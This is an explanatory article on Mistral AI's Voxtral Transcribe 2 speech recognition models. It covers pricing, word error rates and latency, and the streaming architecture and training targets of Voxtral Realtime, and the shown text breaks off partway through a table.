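# Voxtral Transcribe 2: Mistral's speech recognition models of February 2026

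## What Mistral released, and how speech recognition is measured

Voxtral Transcribe 2 is a pair of speech recognition models that the Paris company Mistral AI released on 4 February 2026. Speech recognition, also called speech-to-text or automatic speech recognition (ASR), turns speech into written text. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 transcribes finished recordings, such as interviews or board meetings. Voxtral Realtime transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking, which live subtitles and voice assistants require.

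Both models cover the same 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Developers can send audio to either model through Mistral's API, a service that other programs call over the internet. *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026), Mistral AI's launch post, lists prices of $0.003 a minute for Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 and $0.006 a minute for Voxtral Realtime, or 18 and 36 cents an hour.

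Voxtral Realtime is also free to download. Its weights (the numbers that the network learned in training) are open, so anyone may copy them and run the model on their own machine. The licence, Apache 2.0, permits commercial use without a fee. Mistral has not released the weights of Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2. According to The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition at $0.003 per minute*, customers could use that model only through the API, a test page and Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot. Only Voxtral Realtime could run entirely on a customer's smartphone or laptop, since the public cannot download the other model, although VentureBeat's *Mistral drops Voxtral Transcribe 2, an open-source speech model* describes the whole release this way.

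Each model has several names. Mistral's documentation also calls Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 "Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2", and its API name at launch was `voxtral-mini-latest`. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*, gives Voxtral Realtime's official name as Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602. The "4B" stands for about four billion parameters and "2602" for February 2026. Its API name is `voxtral-mini-transcribe-realtime-2602`.

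The table below compares the two models, based on the launch post and two parts of Mistral AI's developer documentation, *Speech Transcription* and *Realtime*. "Not listed" means that Mistral does not name the feature among that model's capabilities.

| | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | Voxtral Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Finished recordings, up to 3 hours per request | Live audio |
| Languages | 13 | The same 13 |
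| Speaker labels (diarization) | Yes | No |
| Start and end time of each word | Yes | Not listed |
| Custom vocabulary (context biasing) | Up to 100 words or phrases | Not listed |
| Adjustable delay | Does not apply | Yes |
| Weights | Closed | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| List price per minute | $0.003 | $0.006 |

Neither model offers live transcription and speaker labels at the same time. Mistral warns in its documentation that live transcription is "currently not compatible" with the setting that turns on speaker labels, a feature known as diarization. This matters for call centres, one of the uses Mistral proposed at launch, where software would transcribe calls as they happen and diarization would separate the agent's words from the customer's.

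Mistral released audio models both before and after Voxtral Transcribe 2. Its first, Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini, came out on 15 July 2025 with open weights and could answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it (Willison, *Voxtral*, 2025). Voxtral 3, launched on 20 October 2026, extends transcription to more than 50 languages but, according to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), includes no model that the public can download. The catalogue entry for Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, Mistral AI's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026), lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026 and directs new customers to Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3.

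### From sound to text

A Voxtral model has three parts. The encoder takes in sound in very short slices and turns each slice into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the slice and the sound around it. The adapter merges neighbouring vectors, which shortens the sequence and reduces the computation needed to process it. The decoder is a language model, the kind of network used in chatbots. It writes the transcript one token (a word, a piece of a word or a special symbol) at a time, basing each one on the sound and the text it has already written. The earlier text helps when the sound is ambiguous, as with "their" and "there".

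Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 does batch, or offline, transcription, which starts once the whole recording is available. An encoder for batch work can therefore use the sound before and after any given moment. Voxtral Realtime does streaming transcription, which has to produce text while the audio is still arriving, without much of the later sound that a batch model can use.

All streaming transcription involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. When a speaker says "fourteen", the first part of the audio contains a complete English word, "four". A streaming model that writes it immediately gets the number wrong, but if it waits another quarter of a second, it has the second syllable and gets the number right. A batch model doesn't have this problem because the rest of the word is already in the file. The tradeoff is harsher in languages where a decisive word, such as a German verb, comes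 late in the sentence.

Early mistakes also tend to stay, because the decoder of Voxtral Realtime only adds tokens to the end, while many commercial services send provisional text first and correct it afterwards. For captions, Mistral's documentation suggests running two copies of the stream side by side, one with a delay of 240 milliseconds (ms) and one with 2,400 ms, then showing the fast text first and replacing it with the slow text as that arrives.

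Developers have often built streaming systems from batch models by feeding them audio in short chunks. *Voxtral Realtime*, Mistral's technical paper on the model (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2026), argues that this approach is flawed because a batch model learns to transcribe using the sound that follows each moment, and then has to work without it. As the permitted delay shrinks, this mismatch grows and accuracy falls. The paper's alternative is to train a model for streaming from the start, so that during training, too, it has only past sound and a limited stretch of what comes next.

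Speech recognition models are usually compared with Whisper, a batch model from OpenAI that developers can download or use through an API. Liu and colleagues call it the most widely deployed offline transcription system, and their main result is that Voxtral Realtime performs on a par with it at a delay of 480 ms. Whisper is a fair reference because many people know how it behaves, but it was introduced in a 2023 paper and newer batch models outperform it. In Mistral's own tests, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 makes fewer errors than Whisper in all 13 languages. Matching Whisper on live audio is a real achievement, but it still leaves a streaming model some way behind the best batch models.

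### Counting errors

Nearly every accuracy figure for these models is a word error rate, or WER. An evaluator takes a correct transcript, normally one that a person has checked, lines it up with the model's output and counts three kinds of error: words that the model replaced with others (substitutions, S), words that it left out (deletions, D) and words that it added (insertions, I). With N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

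WER = (S + D + I) / N

Lower is better. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, from an independent firm that tests AI models, includes a worked example with a correct transcript of six words:

| Correct transcript | the | cat | sat | on | the | – | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | – | cat | is | on | the | big | mat |
| Error | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | |

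Three errors over six words give a WER of 3 / 6, or 50%. If the texts can be lined up in more than one way, WER uses the alignment with the fewest errors. The rate can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the correct transcript and a model can add any number of extra words. All errors count equally, so writing "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams" raises the rate as much as writing "a" for "the".

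Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so evaluators use the character error rate (CER), which applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. The choice of unit can change a score considerably, because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as an error. Liu and colleagues scored Korean by WER in February 2026, but the charts in Mistral AI's *Voxtral 3* use CER for Korean, Thai, Chinese and Japanese. Averages from the two generations of Voxtral are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same test set.

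Before counting errors, evaluators normalise both texts by rewriting them in a common form (lower case, no punctuation, "25" for "twenty-five", "I am" for "I'm") so that differences of style do not count. The rules are a matter of judgement, and Artificial Analysis revised its own in both April and May 2026, so error rates are safe to compare only when they were calculated under the same rules.

Mistral's main multilingual test is FLEURS, a small public set of sentences read aloud in many languages. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post of December 2026, puts FLEURS at about three hours of speech per language. That is perhaps 25,000 words at an ordinary reading pace, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one language is about 25 words. Speech read aloud is also far tidier than conversation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Whisper's error rate in English was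 4.0% on FLEURS and 14.6% on CallHome, a collection of telephone conversations. A low error rate on FLEURS is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will transcribe a noisy call.

Averages need some care as well. The FLEURS average gives each language equal weight, however many people speak it, and one bad language can move it a long way. Whisper averages 8.2% over the 13 languages and Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 averages 5.9%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. But Whisper's error rate in Hindi is 28.9%, against 10.3% for Mistral's model. Without Hindi the averages are 6.5% and 5.5%, and the gap shrinks to a single point. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. Going from 4% to 5% is one point, though it means a quarter more errors.)

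### Target delay and latency

Voxtral Realtime has a setting called the target delay, which sets the minimum time between the sound of a word and when the model may start to write it. According to the model card, Mistral AI's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, users can choose any multiple of 80 ms from 80 to 1,200 ms, or 2,400 ms, and the company recommends 480 ms.

Latency is the time a user waits for text. It includes the target delay, computing time and, for API users, the time needed to send data over the network. The part a user can configure is the target delay, but Mistral AI advertised latency "configurable down to sub-200ms" in its launch post, and both The Decoder and VentureBeat repeated the figure as the model's latency.

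The difference is large. In *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), a paper on improving streaming models, researchers ran the downloadable version of Voxtral Realtime at four settings and measured when the words came out:

| Target delay | Median measured delay |
|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s |
| 960 ms | 1.65 s |

Each measured delay is 0.69 seconds above the setting. Raising the setting by 480 ms adds 480 ms to the wait, as it should, but no setting removed the fixed 0.69 seconds in this test. Even the shortest target delay produced a median of about three quarters of a second, so it would be unwise to read "sub-200ms" as a promise about how soon text appears on a screen. It is hard to tell from these figures alone how much another server or another way of timing each word would reduce the 0.69 seconds.

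Comparing the model's delay with that of rival services is even harder, because companies start and stop timing at different moments. Artificial Analysis measures the time from the end of speech to the arrival of the final text, including network time. Liu and colleagues give no delay for the commercial services in their accuracy tables because, they say, each service defines it differently.

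## How Voxtral Realtime turns live sound into vectors

Voxtral Realtime can work on live audio because its encoder is causal, meaning that it uses only present and past sound. The encoder computes each vector once and never has to revise it. The table shows how a ten-second clip passes from the microphone to the text decoder, with dimensions from Liu and colleagues' *Voxtral Realtime*.

| Stage | Units per second | Units in ten seconds | Numbers in each unit |
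|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | 160,000 samples | 1 |
| Spectrogram | 100 | 1,000 frames | 128 |
| Encoder output | 50 | 500 vectors | 1,280 |
| Adapter output | 12.5 | 125 vectors | 3,072 |

The sequence gets shorter even though the clip grows from 160,000 numbers to 384,000. The decoder, by far the largest part of the model, processes them in just 125 steps.

### From waveform to spectrogram

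The waveform is a series of air-pressure measurements, or samples, taken 16,000 times a second (16 kHz). A single sample is almost useless for recognising speech, because vowels and consonants differ in their mix of frequencies. The software therefore first computes a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Hugging Face's *VoxtralRealtime*, the documentation for a version of the model in a popular open-source library, lists the settings. The software analyses a window of 400 samples (25 ms), moves forward 160 samples (the "hop", 10 ms) and repeats. This yields 100 overlapping frames a second.

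Each frame has 128 frequency bands, or bins, spaced on the Mel scale. The scale follows human hearing, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Each bin holds the logarithm of the energy in its band, so a quiet consonant still registers beside a loud vowel. The full name, log-Mel spectrogram, comes from this logarithm and the Mel scale.

According to the developer acceldium's notes on converting the model to another file format, *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602 GGUF*, Whisper scales the spectrogram by a maximum taken from the audio, while Voxtral Realtime uses a fixed maximum. A fixed value suits live audio because the loudest moment of a stream can't be known until the stream ends.

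### The causal encoder

The encoder begins with two small convolutions. A convolution slides a filter along the sequence and combines each frame with its neighbours, using weights learned in training. A causal filter three frames wide covers the current frame and the two before it, rather than one on each side as an ordinary filter does, so it doesn't have to wait for later sound. That is why *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, counts causal convolution among the core techniques of streaming. The second convolution moves two frames at a time, which halves the rate from 100 frames a second to 50.

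Together the two filters reach back four frames from the newest one. Hugging Face's version processes live audio eight spectrogram frames (80 ms) at a time, so the first output for each new piece depends partly on frames from the piece before. The software therefore keeps the last four frames in a history buffer, which makes the vectors the same as if the audio had been processed in one piece. Without the buffer, it would have to use zeros in place of those frames, which would change the vectors where two pieces meet.

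Next come 32 layers of attention, an operation that updates each vector with a weighted mixture of other vectors. For the vector at position i, a layer computes a query, q. For each position j that it may use, it computes a key, k, and a value, v. The better the query matches a key, the more the corresponding value counts:

output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / 8) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / 8)

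The 8 is the square root of 64, the number of entries in each query and key. Each layer does this calculation in 32 parallel "heads", each with its own weights, and then passes every vector separately through a small feed-forward network.

Voxtral Realtime's attention is causal because j and m run only from i − 749 to i. In Whisper's encoder they run over the whole window, before and after i, so its attention is bidirectional. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, explain the consequence in *Streaming Requests & Realtime API in vLLM*, written with Meta and Mistral. With causal attention, each output is final as soon as its input arrives, whereas with bidirectional attention, any new sound can change all the earlier outputs.

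When someone says "fourteen", the encoder produces the same vectors for "four" whether or not "teen" follows, because it has no lookahead. The decoder combines the two parts, and the target delay gives it time to do so. The encoder works identically at every delay setting.

Forbidding each vector from using even the next one avoids a long delay. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) shows that lookahead accumulates from layer to layer. If every vector uses the next one in the first layer, then in the second layer that next vector already contains information from the one after it, and so on through the layers. One vector of lookahead (20 ms) in each of 32 layers would add up to 640 ms, more than the entire 480 ms target delay that Mistral recommends.

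### A window of fifteen seconds

The range in the formula limits each vector's attention to the latest 750 vectors, including itself, which is 15 seconds of audio at 50 vectors a second. The range slides forward with the audio. With causal attention alone, each vector could draw on the entire past, so memory and the computation per vector would keep growing for as long as the audio continued.

The window reduces both computation and memory use. An hour of speech produces 180,000 encoder vectors. With unlimited history, each head would compare about 16 billion pairs of vectors; with the window, it compares about 135 million, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the audio. The encoder needs to store only the keys and values of the last 750 positions (its KV cache). At two bytes per number, these take up about 200 megabytes across all 32 layers, whether the stream has run for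 a minute or a day. Keeping a full hour would take about 47 gigabytes.

Sound from more than 15 seconds ago can still have some influence. A vector from 15 seconds ago contains traces of the 15 seconds before it, so over 32 layers, information from about eight minutes earlier can in principle reach the current vector, though it is hard to say how much of it survives.

The encoder also has to represent position in a stream of any length. Whisper's encoder adds a fixed pattern for each position in its window. Voxtral Realtime instead uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention depend on the distance between two vectors, so a three-second gap is represented the same way in the first minute of a stream as in the fifth hour.

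### The adapter

The adapter joins four consecutive encoder vectors end to end, giving 5,120 numbers, and reduces them to the 3,072 that the decoder takes as input. Each resulting vector covers 80 ms of sound, so the target delay is a multiple of 80 ms.

The factor of four comes from Mistral's 2025 paper on its first audio models, *Voxtral*, which compared 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 vectors a second. Accuracy on FLEURS in English and French barely fell at 25 or 12.5, but at 6.25 the French error rate rose by more than a percentage point. The model scored 1.5 points higher on spoken questions at 12.5 than at 50. The researchers suspected that at 12.5 a vector holds about as much information as a text token, the unit the decoder was already trained to process. These experiments used a bidirectional encoder. Liu and colleagues adopted the same factor for Voxtral Realtime, and the result plausibly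 carries over, but they give no new comparison.

In practice, the decoder receives more than 12.5 inputs per second of original audio, because the software adds silence before and after the speech. In acceldium's test, a 24-second file produced 349 inputs instead of 300.

### The size of each part

Liu and colleagues give the encoder 970 million parameters, the adapter 25 million and the decoder 3.4 billion. The total is 4.4 billion.

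The encoder has about 970 million parameters, based on the dimensions in Hugging Face's documentation. Each of its 32 layers has four attention matrices of 1,280 × 2,048 and three feed-forward matrices of 1,280 × 5,120, or about 30 million parameters. The layers total 965 million, and the convolutions add about 5 million. The programmer antirez, in *Voxtral Realtime 4B Pure C Implementation*, and mlx-community's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* both put the encoder too low, at about 0.6 billion. That figure may have been carried over from Whisper, whose encoder has 640 million.

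Antirez's description of the adapter fits the paper. The two matrices he describes, 5,120 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 3,072, have 25 million parameters in total, whereas the wider adapter that acceldium describes would have about 75 million.

The two encoders are closely related. The Whisper column below combines the comparison by Liu and colleagues with the dimensions of the largest model in Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the preprint that introduced Whisper.

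| | Whisper encoder | Voxtral Realtime encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bidirectional | Causal |
| Window | Fixed, 30 seconds | Sliding, 15 seconds |
| Layers | 32 | 32 |
| Numbers per vector | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Attention heads | 20 | 32 |
| Position | Sinusoidal | RoPE |
| Parameters | 640 million | 970 million |

Hugging Face's documentation calls Voxtral Realtime's encoder "a Whisper encoder", which is a fair description of its layout, but Mistral trained the network from scratch. The extra 330 million parameters come from additional attention heads (about 126 million) and SwiGLU, a feed-forward design with three matrices per layer instead of two (about 210 million), rather than from causality. Voxtral Realtime matches Whisper at a delay of 480 ms, but its encoder is about 50% larger, so the result doesn't show the effect of causality alone.

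### Why offline models lose accuracy on short chunks

Whisper's encoder takes 30 seconds of sound, or 3,000 spectrogram frames, and the software pads shorter audio with silence. When a developer cuts a live stream into chunks, some cuts fall in the middle of a word. Shorter chunks also differ more from the audio used in training, because a larger share of each chunk lies just before a cut, where the later sound is missing. The last half-second makes up 5% of a ten-second chunk and 50% of a one-second chunk.

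Macháček, Dabre and Bojar (2023), in *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System*, built a cleverer version. Their program, Whisper-Streaming, adds each new chunk to a buffer of up to about 30 seconds, transcribes the whole buffer again and releases only the words on which two consecutive passes agree. They tested it on speeches from the European Parliament and their interpretation into German and Czech. These are the word error rates when they left computing time out of account:

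| | Offline | 1-second chunks | 0.5-second chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| German | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Czech | 12.3% | 13.8% | 15.8% |

The trend isn't smooth (two-second chunks did slightly worse than one-second chunks), but halving the chunk from one second to half a second made results 1.1 to 2.0 points worse in every language. Because the system waits for two passes to agree, half-second chunks had an average delay of a second or more, not counting computing time.

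Repeated passes also take more computation than a causal encoder, which processes the audio once. According to *WhisperKit* (2025), a paper on running Whisper on users' own devices, streaming one minute of audio takes 60 or more encoder passes, equivalent to processing as much as 30 minutes of audio.

In tests like these, the model makes more errors both because the later sound is missing and because it has never learned to do without it. An experiment by Jia and colleagues partly separates these effects. They cut English speech into chunks of 768 ms and allowed no lookahead. A small model trained only on complete recordings had an error rate of 23.8% on the chunks, against 6.4% with the full audio. After further training on chunks, the error rate was 9.0%, against 5.5% with the full audio. Chunking therefore added 17.4 percentage points of error before the further training and 3.5 points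 after it. The exact split is uncertain because the test used only 95 utterances and the second model had trained for longer overall, but the difference is far too big to dismiss. It supports Mistral's case for training a model on streaming from the start.

But training can't replace the missing sound. In *Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a mid-sized Whisper model for streaming on 5,800 hours of company earnings calls. Its error rate still rose from 16.9% with 1.5-second chunks to 26.9% with 100 ms chunks. Some of the additional errors were in formatting. For example, the model could write "1.3 million dollars" instead of "$1.3 million", because a speaker names the currency after the number. On the same calls, the fine-tuned model beat Whisper-Streaming with small chunks but not with large ones, as one would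 expect if the mismatch between training and use matters most at short delays.

A model can also be trained for streaming without being strictly causal. *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes an encoder in which each frame uses both earlier and later frames in its chunk, along with stored results from earlier chunks. The paper criticizes frame-by-frame processing for its computational overhead. Voxtral Realtime reduces this overhead by handling 80 ms at a time, but small steps are still slow on some hardware. In antirez's program, the encoder took 2.9 seconds to process a one-minute clip in a single batch and 15.8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues tested several of their design choices separately, but not the causal encoder. It is still unknown whether a chunk-based encoder of the same size, with the same training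 data, would do as well at 480 ms.

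## How the model decides when to write each word

The decoder receives 12.5 audio vectors a second, but people usually speak only two or three words a second. In *Stream Everything*, his slides on Mistral's streaming models, Patrick von Platen (2026) writes that "audio is moving faster than text". Voxtral Realtime still writes one token for every vector, and most of these tokens mean "no text yet". Next-token prediction therefore determines both the text and its timing, so the model needs no separate program to detect speech or judge when a word is complete.

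### One token every 80 milliseconds

Inside the decoder, each token has an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents it. An audio vector has the same length, so the software can add the two together. Every 80 ms it takes the new audio vector, adds the embedding of the last token that the decoder wrote, and passes the sum through the decoder's 26 layers:

input_t = audio_t + embedding(token_{t−1})

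At each step, the model outputs one token, and the software adds the token's embedding to the next audio vector. This keeps the sequence at 12.5 positions a second. Alternating between audio and text positions would make it twice as long.

To choose the token, the decoder computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

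Most of this vocabulary comes from Ministral 3B, the Mistral language model that supplied the decoder's initial weights. *Voxtral Realtime* describes two more symbols. The padding token, [P], means that the frame has no text. The word-boundary token, [W], means that text starts in the next frame. Neither appears in the user's transcript. Because [P] and [W] share one set of probabilities with the ordinary tokens, the model decides whether to write and what to write in a single prediction.

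### Targets built from timestamps

The model learns this timing from training targets, which give the correct token for every frame of a recording. Building them requires a transcript with the time at which each word ends. *Look Less, Hear Better*, which reproduces the recipe on English data, gives the rule as a formula:

t_k = ⌈e_k / 80 ms⌉ + τ

Here e_k is the time when word k ends, the brackets mean rounding up to a whole frame, and τ is the target delay in frames (6 for 480 ms). In Mistral's version, [W] goes into frame t_k and the word's tokens follow, one per frame. Every remaining frame gets [P]. The value of τ varies during training, and the decoder receives it as an extra input.

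Voxtral Realtime transcribes without forced alignment, which uses a program to match a known transcript to its recording word by word. Liu and colleagues write that the model learns the alignment of sound and text "without relying on forced alignments", but its training targets need a timestamp for every word, and for a large training set these almost certainly came from software. Errors in the timestamps carry over to the model. For example, if they systematically put the ends of words 80 ms too early, the model learns to write one frame too early.

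### A phrase frame by frame

Suppose someone says "Take amoxicillin now" and the target delay is 480 ms. "Take" ends after 240 ms (frame 3), "amoxicillin" after 960 ms (frame 12) and "now" after 1,200 ms (frame 15). "Amoxicillin" is four tokens long, and the other words are one token each. The timings and token counts are invented, but the schedule follows Mistral's rules.

| Frame | Time at end of frame | Sound | Last token (input) | New token (output) |
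|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 80–640 ms | "Take", start of "amoxicillin" | [P] | [P] |
| 9 | 720 ms | "amoxicillin" | [P] | [W] |
| 10 | 800 ms | "amoxicillin" | [W] | Take |
| 11 | 880 ms | "amoxicillin" | Take | [P] |
| 12–17 | 960–1,360 ms | end of "amoxicillin", "now", silence | [P] | [P] |
| 18 | 1,440 ms | silence | [P] | [W] |
| 19 | 1,520 ms | silence | [W] | am |
| 20 | 1,600 ms | silence | am | ox |
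| 21 | 1,680 ms | silence | ox | ic |
| 22 | 1,760 ms | silence | ic | illin |
| 23 | 1,840 ms | silence | illin | now |
| 24 | 1,920 ms | silence | now | [P] |

The target delay determines when a word starts to appear. The first piece of "amoxicillin" comes out 560 ms after the speaker finishes the word, which is the target delay plus one frame for [W]. Each further token takes another frame, so the last piece comes out at 800 ms. Long names and technical terms therefore take longer to complete than short words at the same setting.

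"Now" is due in frame 21, but the decoder is still writing "amoxicillin", so it can't be written until frame 23. It has no [W] of its own. Under Mistral's rule, words that share an emission frame form a group with a single [W] at the front. The paper doesn't specify whether a word that falls due while another is still being written also joins the group, so the table is based on the assumption that it does.

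The speaker has finished by frame 15, but two of the three words come out later. The software adds silence to the end of the stream so that the decoder has enough frames to write them. The model must also learn not to stop too soon. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, putting the end-of-transcript token directly after the last word made the retrained model stop early and drop words, so the recipe inserts six [P] frames before that token.

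The delay measured in the same paper exceeded the target by 0.69 seconds, and this schedule explains only part of that excess. The measure counts the audio consumed before a word is complete and excludes computing time, so a faster server wouldn't reduce it. Rounding up to a whole frame adds 40 ms on average and [W] adds 80 ms, with more for words of several tokens. The paper attributes the excess to hesitation by the decoder and to the later tokens needed to settle a word. But after retraining on different timestamps, the excess was still 0.67 seconds at all four settings, so some of it may come from the test software or the way it timed the words.

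A fixed schedule can also delay words unnecessarily. A listener might recognise "amoxicillin" before its last syllable, whereas "four" could still become "fourteen", yet the training targets set the same delay for both. *Look Less, Hear Better* tests an alternative that uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several transcripts of the same clip, and training favours those with fewer errors and, to a lesser extent, earlier words. At the 480 ms setting, the median delay fell from 1.17 to 1.04 seconds, and the word error rate on eight English test sets fell from 8.3% to 7.8%. Ordinary retraining on the same data reached only 1.15 seconds and 8.2%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mistral's schedule can therefore be improved, though in this test the delay fell by only about a tenth of a second.

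### Delayed Streams Modeling

Mistral adapted this design from Delayed Streams Modeling (DSM), a method from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. Kyutai traces it to Moshi, its earlier model for spoken conversation. Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling*, place text and sound side by side on the same time grid before training starts, and then shift the text later. With x for the sound, y for the text and τ for the shift, the model learns to predict

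P(y_t | x_1, …, x_{t+τ}, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

A toy example shows why the model needs a delay. Let each x_t be 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss, and let y_t be 1 exactly when x_t and x_{t+1} differ. Without a delay, the model must write y_t before it receives x_{t+1}, so even a perfect model can only guess. With a delay of one step, it is always right. Speech is less clear-cut, because some ambiguities, such as an unfamiliar name, may be resolved only much later in the conversation, after any practical delay has passed.

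The same method also works in reverse: if the sound comes after the text, the model turns text into speech. Kyutai's speech recognition models already had a padding token and a word-start token. Mistral changed several other parts of the design:

| | Kyutai's DSM | Voxtral Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Discrete codes from an audio compression model | Vectors from a causal encoder |
| Delay counted from | Start of the word | End of the word |
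| Boundary token | Before every word | Once per group of words |
| Text vocabulary | 4,000 tokens, made for English speech | Vocabulary of Ministral 3B |

Voxtral Realtime counts its delay from the end of a word, so a 480 ms delay always gives the decoder the whole word and almost half a second more. If the 480 ms ran from the start of "amoxicillin", [W] would fall in frame 10, while the speaker was still saying the word. Kyutai's models count from the start, so a 500 ms delay in one of them is a tighter constraint than 480 ms in Voxtral Realtime, especially for long words.

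The main older design for streaming is the neural transducer. It has a "blank" symbol that resembles [P], but a blank moves the model on to the next frame of sound, and the model can write several tokens for the current frame before that. A transducer can also learn from transcripts without timestamps, because its training considers every possible alignment with the recording. Zeghidour and colleagues object that this search makes training computationally demanding. They add that a transducer's decisions change which parts of the network run at each step, which makes it hard to process many streams together. In DSM every stream does the same work in every frame, and Kyutai reports that one H100, a data-centre GPU, can transcribe 400 live streams at once. However, DSM needs timestamps for training, which Zeghidour and colleagues name as a limitation because it reduces the amount of human-checked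 data available. For their first training stage, they took both the transcripts and the word times from a version of Whisper.

### Fast speech and the limit of 12.5 tokens a second

One token per frame also means at most 12.5 tokens a second, or 750 a minute, including [W]. A simple calculation shows when this could become a problem. If someone speaks r words a minute, each word takes n tokens on average, and a share g of the words has its own [W], the decoder needs

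r × (n + g) / 60 tokens a second.

Transcribing a fast English speaker at 250 words a minute takes 9.6 tokens a second, with an assumed 1.3 tokens per word and a [W] before every word. This is within the limit of 12.5. In a language with four tokens per word, 150 words a minute would take all 12.5, and at 200 words a minute the text alone would need 13.3. The decoder would then fall about two seconds behind after half a minute of uninterrupted speech, and would catch up only when the speaker paused. If the interpretation used in the table is right, grouping helps because words that have to wait for earlier ones need no [W] of their own.

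Ordinary speech seems to stay well below the limit. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) built a smaller model that also takes one step every 80 ms. It waited in 67% of steps on English audiobooks and 75% on spontaneous Japanese, so it averaged about four text tokens a second in English and three in Japanese. These averages cover whole recordings, including pauses, so short bursts can be much denser. The figures also depend on how a vocabulary splits words, so those for Voxtral Realtime may differ, particularly in languages such as Hindi and Arabic.

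A higher token rate would raise the limit, but more of the tokens would mean "wait". Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment*, compared several rates for a model that translates and transcribes live speech. With a token every 20 ms, about 90% of the tokens in their English-to-Japanese example would have meant "wait", and models with steps shorter than 80 ms learned to output "wait" too often. With a token every 120 or 200 ms, the text of fast speech might not fit. At 80 ms it always fit, so they chose that rate, which Mistral also uses.

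Koshkin and colleagues' model still tended to fall behind after long silences or ambiguous passages. To correct this, they trained it further on examples in which the text was artificially late and the model had to catch up. This reduced the average translation delay by 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the language. Liu and colleagues describe no such step for Voxtral Realtime. Transcription probably needs it less, because the words come out in the order the speaker says them.

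### Why Mistral groups words

Liu and colleagues compared grouping with placing a [W] between all words, including those due in the same frame. They tracked the error rate on three FLEURS languages during training. The model with grouping learned much faster and ended with fewer errors.

Mistral's explanation is that grouping preserves more of what the decoder learned as a language model. Ministral 3B learned from ordinary text, in which "of" is often followed directly by "the". A [W] between them would create a sequence that was absent from that training, making it harder for the decoder to use what it learned about which words tend to follow each other. With grouping, the tokens within each group follow one another as they do in written text, although [P] and [W] still appear between groups.

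An experiment by Takagi and colleagues suggests that a model can work without the boundary token. When they removed it, the average character error rate in Japanese fell from 7.3% to 6.6%, while the word error rate in English barely changed (from 6.5% to 6.6%). But the token is also useful for timing. In Kyutai's design, subtracting the fixed delay from the position of each boundary token gives the start of the word to within 80 ms. Grouping loses some of this timing information, as with "now" in the table, which may be one reason why Mistral doesn't list word timestamps among the features of Voxtral Realtime.

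Even without boundary tokens, a model can lose much of the original language model's ability to predict text. Takagi and colleagues tested their models on text alone, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On English transcripts, perplexity rose from 59 for the original language model to about 480,000 for the version without a boundary token. Much of the probability went to [P], but even with [P] excluded, perplexity was about 47,000. The test is harsh because the model was trained to wait for sound and gets none. Still, grouping preserves knowledge only in a relative sense, and the decoder of Voxtral Realtime probably no longer works well as a chatbot.

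Takagi and colleagues propose splitting the prediction in two. Their model first computes b, the probability of waiting, and then gives each text token the probability (1 − b) × P_text, where P_text covers only the original vocabulary. This lowered the English error rate from 6.6% to 6.2% and the Japanese rate from 6.6% to 6.5%. These gains are small and were measured with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters, about a quarter the size of Mistral's decoder, so it is unclear how much Voxtral Realtime would benefit.

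### Eleven minutes of context and 32 frames of silence

The decoder's attention covers the latest 8,192 positions. Each position represents 80 ms, so this is about 11 minutes of both text and sound. A name that came up five minutes ago can therefore still influence how the model spells it now. The window slides along with the stream and doesn't limit its length, but the vLLM recipe for Mistral AI's model sets a default maximum of 131,072 tokens per session, or about three hours.

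What comes at the very start of a stream has a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Liu and colleagues put silence before the first sound, with a [P] for each silent frame, and measured the average error rate on four groups of tests at the 480 ms setting:

| Tests | No silence | 16 silent frames | 32 silent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
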